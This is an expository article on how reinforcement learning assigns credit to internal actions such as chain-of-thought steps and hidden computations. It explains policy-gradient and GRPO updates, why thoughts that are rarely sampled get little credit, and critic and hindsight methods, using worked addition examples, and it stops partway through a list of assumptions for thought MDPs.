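# Credit assignment for internal cognitive actions in reinforcement learning

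## Internal actions and how reinforcement learning assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts and receives a score, or reward, for the outcome. A training procedure then changes the program to make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Some actions affect the outside world, such as a chess move or a turn of a robot's wheel. Others are internal, such as planning, recalling something or writing a note to itself. An internal action changes the agent's later choices but does not change the outside world or earn reward directly.

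Suppose a language model has to add 47, 38 and 26. On most attempts it writes a total straight away, and the total is often wrong. On about one attempt in ten it first writes that 47 + 38 = 85 and that 85 + 26 = 111, and then answers 111. A checker looks only at the final number and gives 1 point or 0. Training raises the probability of everything in the successful answer, including the partial sums, and after enough rounds the model writes partial sums most of the time.

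If the model had never written a partial sum, the checker would still have rewarded direct answers that happened to be right, but there would have been no answers with partial sums for the reward to strengthen. It is hard to say whether the habit could have arisen anyway, perhaps as a side effect of training on something else, and the answer depends a good deal on what "never" means.

One reason to ask how reinforcement learning assigns credit to internal actions is to find out whether training can create new ways of reasoning or only makes existing ones more frequent. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already discovers by sampling. Another reason is to find out whether training can create an agent that thinks about reward itself, a dispute strongly influenced by Alex Turner's 2022 essay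 "Reward is not the optimization target". It is unclear how reward could strengthen the thought "what will the grader like?" in an agent that never has it.

In either case it helps to ask separately whether the thought occurs, whether it gets credit when it does, and whether the model then starts using it on other questions. Each can easily happen without the next. A model can write correct partial sums but get the last addition wrong, so the partial sums are penalized along with the error. Or it can get credit for writing partial sums on one question and still guess on all the others.

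### The vocabulary, applied to the sum

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, an action is the next word (strictly a token, which may be only a piece of a word), and the situation, or state, is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The reward is the checker's 1 or 0. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the attempt. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

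$$Z_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}R(S_k,A_k)$$

where $R(S_k,A_k)$ is the reward for the action at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. With one reward at the very end and no discounting ($\gamma=1$), every word in an answer has the same return.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that situation. Say the model starts with a partial sum in 10% of its attempts. It gets the sum right 90% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so its average success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. Starting with a partial sum then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and starting any other way has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05.

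Some training methods also use a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a state or an action. A good critic would estimate 0.45 when the question appears and 0.9 once the model has written the first partial sum. Abram Demski explains in the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* that if the expected value rises after an action, the action was good in expectation, so training can use the rise as feedback without tracing the eventual reward back to its source.

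Exploration means trying actions that the policy does not currently favour. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in language models comes mainly from the random sampling of each token. Engineers can adjust it by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, or by adding a term that keeps the probabilities from concentrating on a few tokens. The model in the example tries partial sums only because it occasionally samples the beginning of one.

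Credit assignment is the job of working out which earlier steps were responsible for a reward and changing the agent accordingly. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". An answer to the sum might contain thirty words, but the checker returns one number for all of them. You can't tell from that number that the 85 mattered and the "let me see" before it didn't.

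### The update in symbols

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of sampled actions with positive advantage and lower that of sampled actions with negative advantage. Their basis is a theorem that Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the return it can expect. Then

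$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits that state, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ there. $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase what follows it. For every state and every possible action, the formula takes the change in the weights that makes the action more likely and scales it by the action's expected return.

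Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because nobody knows how well the unwritten words would have paid. So practical methods estimate it from samples. The step takes two small pieces of algebra. First, $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum over all actions into an average over actions that the policy draws. Second, one may subtract from $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ the average return from that state, $V^{\pi}(s)$. Since the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, pushing all of them by the same amount has no effect on average, and the subtraction only reduces noise. What remains is the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, and the formula becomes, without discounting,

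$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over answers that the model produces. The two formulas agree on average, but a single update uses a finite batch of answers. It therefore includes terms only for words the model wrote in that batch, although the exact formula has a term for every possible word.

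Training also needs a number to put in place of the true advantage. For language models a common choice is the group-relative advantage, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set-up close to the sum. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and none for what the reasoning contained. For each question the model wrote $G=16$ answers, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, had the advantage

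$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards vary). The other fifteen answers provide the baseline that a critic would otherwise estimate. DeepSeek's full objective also removes any gain from moving the probabilities past a set limit in one update, and it adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

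Suppose that in a group of sixteen answers, two use partial sums and are both right, while six of the other fourteen are right by direct guess. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token in an answer gets the same value. The "let me see" therefore gets as much credit as the 85, and each of the six lucky guesses gets as much as a careful calculation. Partial sums do better only on average, with a mean advantage of +1 compared with (6 − 8)/14, or about −0.14, for direct guesses. Demski makes the more general point that if a reward is credited to every action that preceded it, good actions can still be expected to win in the long run, but the estimate is much noisier.

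The division matters most for rare successes. If only one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is about 3.9, nearly four times what a right answer gets in an evenly split group. If no answer is right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a question on which every attempt fails in the same way therefore contributes little or nothing to the update, even though the model may have the most to learn there.

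### Thoughts the agent draws and steps it computes

The internal actions discussed so far have been things the model writes. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) distinguish thinking as an action that the policy selects from thinking as computation inside the policy. Reinforcement learning assigns credit differently in the two cases. They study the first kind, using a "thought MDP", a formal decision problem in which the agent may change an internal thought state instead of acting on the world.

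When a model writes "47 + 38 = 85", it takes a sampled internal action. It draws the text at random from its own probabilities and could have drawn something else, and the update can change the probability of that text directly through $\log\pi_\theta$. To produce the 85, the network may also use a hidden unit that carries the one by becoming active when 7 and 8 make more than nine. This is a computed internal step, because the input and the weights fully determine the unit's value.

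The carrying unit has no probability of its own, so the policy-gradient formula has no term for it. It receives credit through backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the probability of the sampled word. If the 85 has a positive advantage, the update adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever made 85 likely, including the carry. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, which finds the responsible action in a sequence, from structural credit assignment, which finds the responsible parameters in the network.

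Exploration also differs between sampled thoughts and hidden computation. Sampling again can produce a thought that the model has not written before, but a hidden unit behaves differently only if the input or the weights change. A chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, alternates between the two kinds of step. The network computes probabilities for the next word, and a word drawn at random from them becomes input to the next round of computation.

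### Three meanings of "never tried"

A thought may have a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every token in their vocabulary a nonzero probability, so exact zeros usually come from rules that engineers add outside the network. One such rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen level and discards the rest. If the level is 0.5 and one token has a probability of 0.6, that token is the only one kept, so the model can't begin a partial sum whose first token has a probability of 0.1. Length limits also make some thoughts impossible. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 after that, so a 40,000-token line of reasoning was impossible until the cap was raised, and then became possible but unlikely.

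Far more often, the probability is positive but so low that the thought never appears within the training budget. If a thought has probability $p$ in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. A thought with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in sixteen answers to a single question. Over the whole of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote roughly 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), so a thought with that probability on every question would have appeared about 5,300 times. If the probability were one in a billion, the chance of the thought appearing at all would have been about 0.5%. These calculations assume that $p$ stays fixed, but each training update changes it.

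Long thoughts are the hardest to reinforce because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution succeeds about 35% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5%. Training on hard problems can therefore produce no correct answer to reward, which *POPE* (2026) identifies as a common obstacle. Even then, the model may have had the right idea in several of its failed attempts and made a mistake later on.

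The remaining meaning applies to computed steps, where the network could perform a computation but never does. For example, a model might have learned column addition from schoolbooks, with the relevant units becoming active only when the numbers are stacked vertically. If every training question puts its sum on a single line, the routine never runs. It doesn't have a small probability of running that more sampling would eventually reveal. A different prompt might activate it at once, and so might a sampled action, if the model happened to write the numbers in a column.

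## Theory: what an update does to a thought that was never sampled

Most thoughts that a model has never sampled still have a small positive probability, and you can calculate how each update changes that probability. The calculation is easiest if you treat each thought as a single action, although a language model builds a thought out of many tokens.

### The softmax update

A network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each action $i$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

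$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

All the probabilities share a denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other action. To see how a policy-gradient update moves the logits, take the logarithm for the sampled action $a$, which is $\log\pi_a=z_a-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating with respect to $z_i$, the first term gives 1 if $i$ is the sampled action and 0 if it isn't, and the second gives $\pi_i$. With a step size $\eta$ and an advantage $A$, the update that Li (2025) derives in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* is therefore

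$$\Delta z_i=\eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[i=a]-\pi_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ stands for that 1 or 0. If the advantage is positive, the sampled action's logit rises by $\eta A(1-\pi_a)$ and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. A negative advantage reverses all the signs. Either way the changes add up to zero.

Suppose a model can begin the sum 47 + 38 + 26 in three ways. It can guess the total (probability 0.7), add the numbers in order (0.299), or round them to 50, 40 and 25 and then correct the total (0.001). Let the step size be 1, and let the sampled thought have an advantage of +1 or −1.

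| | Guess | Add in order | Round and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.00100 |
| After a guess with advantage +1 | 0.809 | 0.190 | 0.00086 |
| After a guess with advantage −1 | 0.562 | 0.437 | 0.00108 |
| After rounding with advantage +1 | 0.608 | 0.388 | 0.00475 |

When a guess succeeds, the logit for rounding falls by only 0.001, but its probability drops by 14%, almost entirely because the other logits have moved. When a guess fails, the probability of rounding rises by about 8%, while that of adding in order rises by 46%. This pattern is general. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a negative update raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. When a habitual thought fails, the most likely alternative therefore gains most, whether or not it is any good.

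If the model happens to try rounding and it works, the probability of rounding rises almost fivefold in one update. But that happens once in a thousand draws at best. Averaging the update over all possible draws gives the exact gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\sum_a \pi_a A_a(\mathbf{1}[i=a]-\pi_i)=\pi_i A_i-\pi_i\sum_a\pi_a A_a=\pi_i\,(Q_i-V)$$

The last step works because the advantages average to zero under the policy. For problems with many states, the corresponding formula has an extra factor for how often the policy visits the state (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*).

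The push on a thought's logit is therefore proportional to its current probability, even if the gradient fully accounts for how good the thought is. Suppose rounding has a probability of 0.001 and always leads to the right answer, while the other two thoughts do so half the time. The average return is then 0.5005, and the exact push on rounding's logit is 0.001 × 0.4995, or about 0.0005. If rounding had a probability of 0.1, the push would be 0.045, about 90 times as large.

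Mei and colleagues illustrate how much a poor start can slow learning, using three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They use exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy gets close to the best action within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy needs more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best action. At this second start, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.851, or 0.0085, for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038, for the second-best. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1.

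Mei and colleagues also prove that exact softmax updates eventually converge to the best action. After $t$ updates, the shortfall in reward is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has along the way. If $c$ is 0.001, it takes ten million updates to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, though the real process may well be faster. Convergence can be very slow when there are many decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action's logit keeps falling for a long initial period.

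Initial probability matters even between equally good thoughts. The research group Geodesic analysed two actions with the same reward and a third with a lower one, and proved that the likelier of the two good actions becomes increasingly more likely than the other. With sampled updates, runs that start with the two good actions equally likely can end with either one dominant, depending on which appeared in the first few samples.

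Tokens that were already likely may lose some of their advantage late in training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify (RLVR), argues that once the likely tokens have stabilized, updates can shift towards tokens with a low initial probability and a high reward. The model still has to sample one of these tokens occasionally for this to happen.

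### Waiting for chance

A thought with a probability of 0.001 is missing from about 98.4% of groups of sixteen answers, but those groups still change its probability. Group-relative advantages add up to zero, so their effects on an absent thought's logit cancel exactly. Suppose eleven of the sixteen answers are guesses, eight of them right, and the other five add in order and are all wrong. Averaged over the group, the update raises the logit for guessing by about 0.31, lowers the logit for adding by the same amount, and leaves the logit for rounding, the absent thought, unchanged. The probability of rounding still drops from 0.001 to 0.00085 because guessing now takes a larger share.

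If the rewards do not balance, the absent thoughts' logits move as well. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits the effect of one update on the total probability of correct tokens into a part from sampled tokens, which can only raise it, and a part from unsampled tokens, which can raise or lower it. The unsampled part can lower it because, when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, every unsampled logit goes down, including those of correct tokens. With $N$ samples, a token of probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled part on average, so that part shrinks as $N$ grows. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did when groups were very large. For the rounding thought, going from 16 samples to 512 raises the chance of seeing it at least once from 1.6% to about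 40%.

Many thoughts are useful only as part of a sequence. If a solution needs ten steps and the model takes each one with probability 0.3, it takes all ten with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six times in a million. Roughly one in 10,600 groups of sixteen attempts would contain a complete solution. If a checker could confirm each step before the model went on, the model would need about 33 single-step tries instead of about 169,000 complete attempts.

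In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a more general result for a simplified language model with fixed features and one correct answer per question. Suppose an answer has $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options, and only a fully correct answer earns reward. In the worst case, it takes on the order of $k^N$ reward checks to learn the questions on which the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) does no better than chance. Checking after every token reduces this to the order of $Nk$. With ten options and ten tokens, that is ten billion checks versus a hundred, ignoring factors that do not depend on $N$ and $k$. The lower bound holds for any algorithm that has only the base model and the outcome reward to work with, whatever its update rule.

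Until the model first succeeds, it may learn nothing, because every advantage is zero in a group where all the answers fail. Even an attempt that got nine of the ten steps right adds nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with $k$ right answers out of $G$, the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. (GRPO is DeepSeek's method with group-relative advantages.) For sixteen answers, this standard deviation is 0 if none is right, 0.24 if one is, and 0.5 if eight are. A lone success has a very large advantage, but its group's update is only about half the size of an evenly split group's.

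More than half of the groups in a training run can have no signal. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics with groups of four. Of 800 logged groups, 55% were entirely wrong and 14.5% entirely right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of groups without signal from the first step, because the other training statistics can look fine after learning has stopped.

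As a simple remedy, Nie and colleagues gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the group-relative version and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the gap between the two versions narrowed, with accuracies of 85.8% and 81.7% respectively. They prove that the average update from all-wrong groups now raises the chance that at least one of the $G$ attempts succeeds. But this update is proportional to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, where $p$ is the chance of success, and in the softmax case $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, so a solution with negligible probability barely becomes more likely.

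### Shared parameters

In this calculation, reward has almost no effect on thoughts the model did not sample. The probability of an unsampled thought changes only as a side effect of changes to the other thoughts, and the direction of the change does not depend on the thought's merit. But the calculation assumes that each thought has its own logit and that updates use only the returns from the model's own attempts. Real systems often drop one of these assumptions.

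A neural network computes all its logits from common weights. In the simplest version each thought $i$ has a list of features $\phi_i$, and its logit is $w\cdot\phi_i$, with the same weights $w$ for every thought. Rewarding thought $a$ then changes the logit of any other thought $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j=\eta A\;\phi_j\cdot\Big(\phi_a-\sum_k\pi_k\phi_k\Big)$$

Broadly, thought $j$ gains if its features resemble those of the rewarded thought more than they resemble the policy's average. In the earlier example with three ways of starting the sum, suppose the network represents rounding and adding in order identically, as "writes intermediate steps", and guessing as something unrelated. If adding in order earns an advantage of +1, the logits of both rise by 0.7. The probability of rounding goes from 0.001 to 0.0021, although the model did not sample it. With separate logits, it would have reached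 only 0.00105.

This works to the extent that thoughts with similar features also have similar value. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a case where it did. They asked a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. When the graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path in training, so it never earned a reward and never improved. When they mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve those and eventually the larger ones too.

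Other easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails on a graph with ten branches. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. So the mixture needs easy problems that reward a habit the hard problem also requires, and it isn't obvious in advance which ones will.

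Sharing can also suppress an action before the agent has any use for it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent that has to walk along a corridor and then take a staircase down. In the corridor "descend" does nothing, so training makes it less likely there. The representation of the staircase resembles that of the corridor, so "descend" becomes less likely at the staircase as well, before the agent has ever reached it. They prove that if the resemblance persists and the action is always worse than the alternatives in the states the agent visits, the action's probability at the unvisited state is at most

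$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the suppression over $T$ updates. In the deep networks they tested, features of visited and unvisited states had correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 throughout training. A bonus for keeping the policy random puts a floor under the probability but does not prevent the decline. By the same mechanism, a model that practised only on sums short enough to do at a glance could all but lose the habit of writing partial sums before it met a sum that required it.

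### Critics that score actions not taken

A critic can supply a value for an action that the agent did not take. In Q-learning, the agent learns an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ by moving it towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $s'$ is the state it has reached. The maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including those it has never taken there. All-action policy gradients use a critic differently. They put its estimates into the full sum $\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$, so each update contains a term for rounding whether or not the model rounded.

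An all-action update changes the probability of a rare thought slowly even with a perfect critic, because the gradient on each logit is still $\pi_i(Q_i-V)$. For the rounding thought, this gradient is about 0.0005 at every update, whereas a sampled update gives one about a thousand times larger once in a thousand draws. The all-action update therefore makes learning steadier. Q-learning can change behavior faster, since an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate ignores how rarely it has chosen that action before. If the estimate for rounding is highest, the agent will round at the next opportunity.

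*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that value estimates for an action are normally learned only from attempts that contain it. For an action the agent has never taken, the critic extrapolates from other actions, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) observes that nothing in the run provides a reference for checking the error. An agent that overrates an action will try it and correct the estimate when the return is lower than predicted, but an agent that underrates an action may never try it, so the error can last indefinitely.

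Learning a good critic can also be harder than the problem it is meant to solve. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues tested several methods on a task in which an agent must pick up a key at the first step, collect apples of varying value for a long stretch, then open a door to a treasure. The all-action critic was theoretically optimal with the true values, but when a network had to learn those values, the critic needed more data than their own method because the varying apple rewards obscured the key's contribution.

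Prakash and Buvanesh tested two critic-like methods on the star graphs. One estimates the value of each reasoning step by having the current model finish the answer several times from that point. None of these attempts succeeded, so every step had a value of zero. The other method has a different model, the prover, finish the answers. They trained two provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the large graphs, and about half of the steps or slightly more then had a nonzero advantage. The model still failed, often filling its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. The method may also have failed because a prover only scores the steps the model wrote and can't add missing ones.

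### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Another way to learn about alternatives is to work backwards from the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how likely it is that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached a certain outcome $y$. If this hindsight probability, $h(a\mid s,y)$, is higher than $\pi(a\mid s)$, the action made the outcome more likely. Meulemans and colleagues turn the comparison into a contribution coefficient:

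$$w(s,a,y)=\frac{h(a\mid s,y)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

In the first example, partial sums appeared in 10% of all attempts but in 0.09/0.45, or 20%, of the successful ones. That is twice their usual frequency, so their coefficient is +1. The coefficient for direct answers is about −0.11. The update applies these coefficients to every action, so even a lucky direct guess can raise the probability of partial sums. Every success pushes the logit for partial sums up by 0.1 × 1. Since 45% of attempts succeed, the average push is 0.045, which equals $\pi_i(Q_i-V)$. The method gets more out of each attempt, but the average push is still scaled by the action's current probability.

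It also needs an accurate $h$, which in practice comes from a classifier trained to predict the action from the outcome. If none of the recorded attempts contains rounding, a classifier that fits them closely gives rounding a hindsight probability near zero. Its coefficient is then about −1, so a success would make rounding less likely, as if rounding had hindered it. The classifier can do better only by generalizing from similar actions, which brings back the problem with critics. For an action whose probability is exactly zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues requires $\pi(a\mid s)>0$.

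Language models pose a further difficulty for hindsight about states. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, this kind of hindsight reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient that credits only sampled actions. A written answer is an extreme case, because the state is the text so far, which includes every word. The method they propose instead, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), estimates which actions made the reward, or learned features of whatever produced it, more likely. With a hundred steps between key and door, COCOA with the true coefficients solved the key-and-door task almost immediately, while state-based hindsight did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA's updates can be biased if the learned coefficients are wrong. The version they tested also sums over every action, which is feasible for a handful of moves but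 not for every possible paragraph, though they note that sampled actions could replace the full sum.

For language-model agents, researchers often replace the classifier with the model itself. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the outcome into the prompt and uses the model's own probabilities as the hindsight distribution. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), a method of this type called HCAPO scores the recorded actions, whereas TreeHCA collects alternatives to them. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a counterfactual method, C3, that replaces one turn with a default and compares the results. Researchers usually have a language model estimate how the task would have gone after the replacement, instead of rerunning it.

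*The Trace Is the State* divides methods for assigning credit to unsampled thoughts into those that predict what an alternative would have been worth and those that execute it. A prediction can be wrong in the same way a critic's can. Executing the alternative gives a reliable answer, but the agent has then tried it, so the method is a form of exploration.

### Data from another agent

The remaining route uses attempts from another source, such as a stronger model or a person. Suppose a teacher rounds in half of its attempts. The standard correction for learning from another policy's data is an importance weight, the learner's probability of the action divided by the teacher's. For rounding that is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Rounding now appears much more often in the data, but each appearance has so little weight that the average push on the logit is again 0.0005. This is the intended result,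 because the correction is designed to recover the learner's own exact gradient.

To learn quickly from the teacher, the learner has to give up at least part of that correction. Without the weights, the average push is about 0.25, five hundred times as large as with them. Practical algorithms commonly clip the weights to keep them close to 1. In the setting Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study, omitting the weights entirely gives the best provable rate, and they conclude that following the true gradient isn't strictly necessary there.

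Training still needs a way to find the thought. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw half of their training answers from the base model and half completely at random, so that no answer has a probability of zero. A random answer matches the correct sequence of $N$ tokens once in $k^N$ attempts on average, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $N$. A teacher that already knows the solution makes this search unnecessary, but a thought that works for the teacher may not work for the learner. If the learner picks up the first line of the rounding method but gets the correction wrong, its answers will be wrong, and training on its own later attempts will remove the habit.

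### Steps that the network computes

Backpropagation credits each hidden unit by its local effect on the probability of the sampled word. This shows whether a unit helps without having to switch it on at random.

A network with a single hidden unit shows how this works and when it fails. The unit is a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It computes $h=\max(0,wx+b)$ and adds $vh$ to the logit $z$ of the word that the model samples. While the unit is active, the derivatives are

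$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}=vx,\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial b}=v,\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}=h$$

Suppose the unit helps with carrying in addition, and let the input $x$ be 3 when the numbers are written in a column and 1 when they are written on one line. The initial values are $w=0.5$, $b=-1$ and $v=2$. For a column, $wx+b$ is 0.5, so the unit is active. If the word had a probability of 0.4 and an advantage of +1, the gradient on its logit is 0.6. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ rises by 0.036, $b$ by 0.012 and $v$ by 0.003.

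When the numbers are on one line, $wx+b$ is −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. A small change in $w$ or $b$ leaves the output at zero, so the derivatives for both are zero. The derivative for $v$ equals $h$, which is also zero, so no reward on that question can change the unit. If $w$ were 2, the unit would be active and might supply what the answer needs, but the gradient at $w = 0.5$ does not reflect this.

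Training on columns can make the unit active on single lines too, because it uses the same $w$ and $b$ for both layouts. Each update like the one above brings $w+b$ closer to zero by 0.048, so about eleven of them would be enough. If every training question has its numbers on one line, the unit stays inactive. Units in real networks are less likely to get stuck this way, because earlier layers can change a unit's input, and many language models use smooth relatives of the ReLU whose slope is rarely exactly zero.

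Even when a unit is active, gradient training can lead it to a worse solution than the best available. Suppose a unit computes $h=\max(0,wx)$, and the probability of a right answer is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, which is 0.5 when the unit is inactive. Two kinds of question are equally common. The first has $x=1$ and a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the second has $x=-1$ and a reward of 3. With $w=0.5$ the unit is active only on the first kind, and the expected total reward for one question of each kind is 0.62 + 1.5 = 2.12. Raising $w$ improves answers to the first kind and doesn't affect the second, so training keeps raising it and the total rises towards 2.5. A large negative $w$ would bring the total close to 3.5, but training doesn't reach it because $w$ would have to pass through zero, where the total is only 2.0, and the gradient pushes $w$ away from zero.

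A network with thousands of units is much less likely to get stuck like this, because some units will probably start out active on the second kind of question. Gradient descent can build elaborate computations from random starting weights, including planning in small agents discussed later. But it has to reach a computation through a series of changes that each help a little, or at least do no harm, and there is no general way to tell beforehand whether such a series exists.

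Geodesic extends its softmax model to hidden patterns of thought by treating each one as a random draw with its own logit, and finds that the initially more likely pattern has the same advantage. But in a deterministic network, several patterns can contribute to the same word at once, and each gets credit according to its local effect. It is therefore uncertain how far the softmax model applies to hidden thought. Geodesic offers it as an aid to intuition and does not claim that language models behave this way.

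A stochastic computation graph represents each quantity in a calculation as a node that is either computed from its inputs or drawn at random. At a random node, the update multiplies the gradient of the draw's log-probability by how well things turned out afterwards. The update uses the chain rule through computed nodes, but it can't do so through a random choice between words because, as Meulemans and colleagues put it, an agent cannot decide "yes" a little bit more.

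When a language model writes 85 in a chain of thought, the carry it computed but didn't write may also get credit from later words, because attention lets the model use values computed at earlier positions when it produces those words.

Changing a computed step can also change which thoughts the model samples. If practice on columns makes the carrying unit active on single lines, the model might write a partial sum there once in ten attempts instead of once in a thousand. A group of sixteen attempts would then contain at least one partial sum 81% of the time, and reward could act on it directly.

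## Theory: when thinking is reinforced although it earns no reward

If a checker grades only the final answer, writing a partial sum earns no reward and delays the answer. When later rewards count for less, that delay reduces the value of the final reward, so it isn't obvious why training would reinforce thinking. Hanna and Corrado work out when it does for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward without being given a model of the world to plan with.

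### The thought MDP

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$. Hanna and Corrado add a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. The policy depends on the environment state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$. At each step it picks either an environment action or a thought action.

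An environment action changes only the world and may earn reward, whereas a thought action changes only $\tau$ and earns zero reward. Each takes one step, so each discounts all later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$. With $\tau$ held fixed, the agent has an ordinary policy for acting in the world, so changing $\tau$ amounts to switching policies. Some planning agents, such as Thinker, plan for a fixed number of steps before each move, but an agent in a thought MDP also chooses when to stop thinking.

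For a language model, the environment state is the question plus any text the checker will grade, and the thought state is the text the checker ignores. The same token, such as "85", can therefore be a thought action in the working and an environment action when given as the answer.

The analysis rests on a few assumptions:

- A given thought action in a given situation always leads to the same thought state. This holds for language models, where writing a token simply appends it to the text.
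- No reward is negative. Otherwise the agent might think only to put off a penalty, since with $\gamma=0.9$ a penalty of 1 counts as just 0.35 after ten steps of delay.
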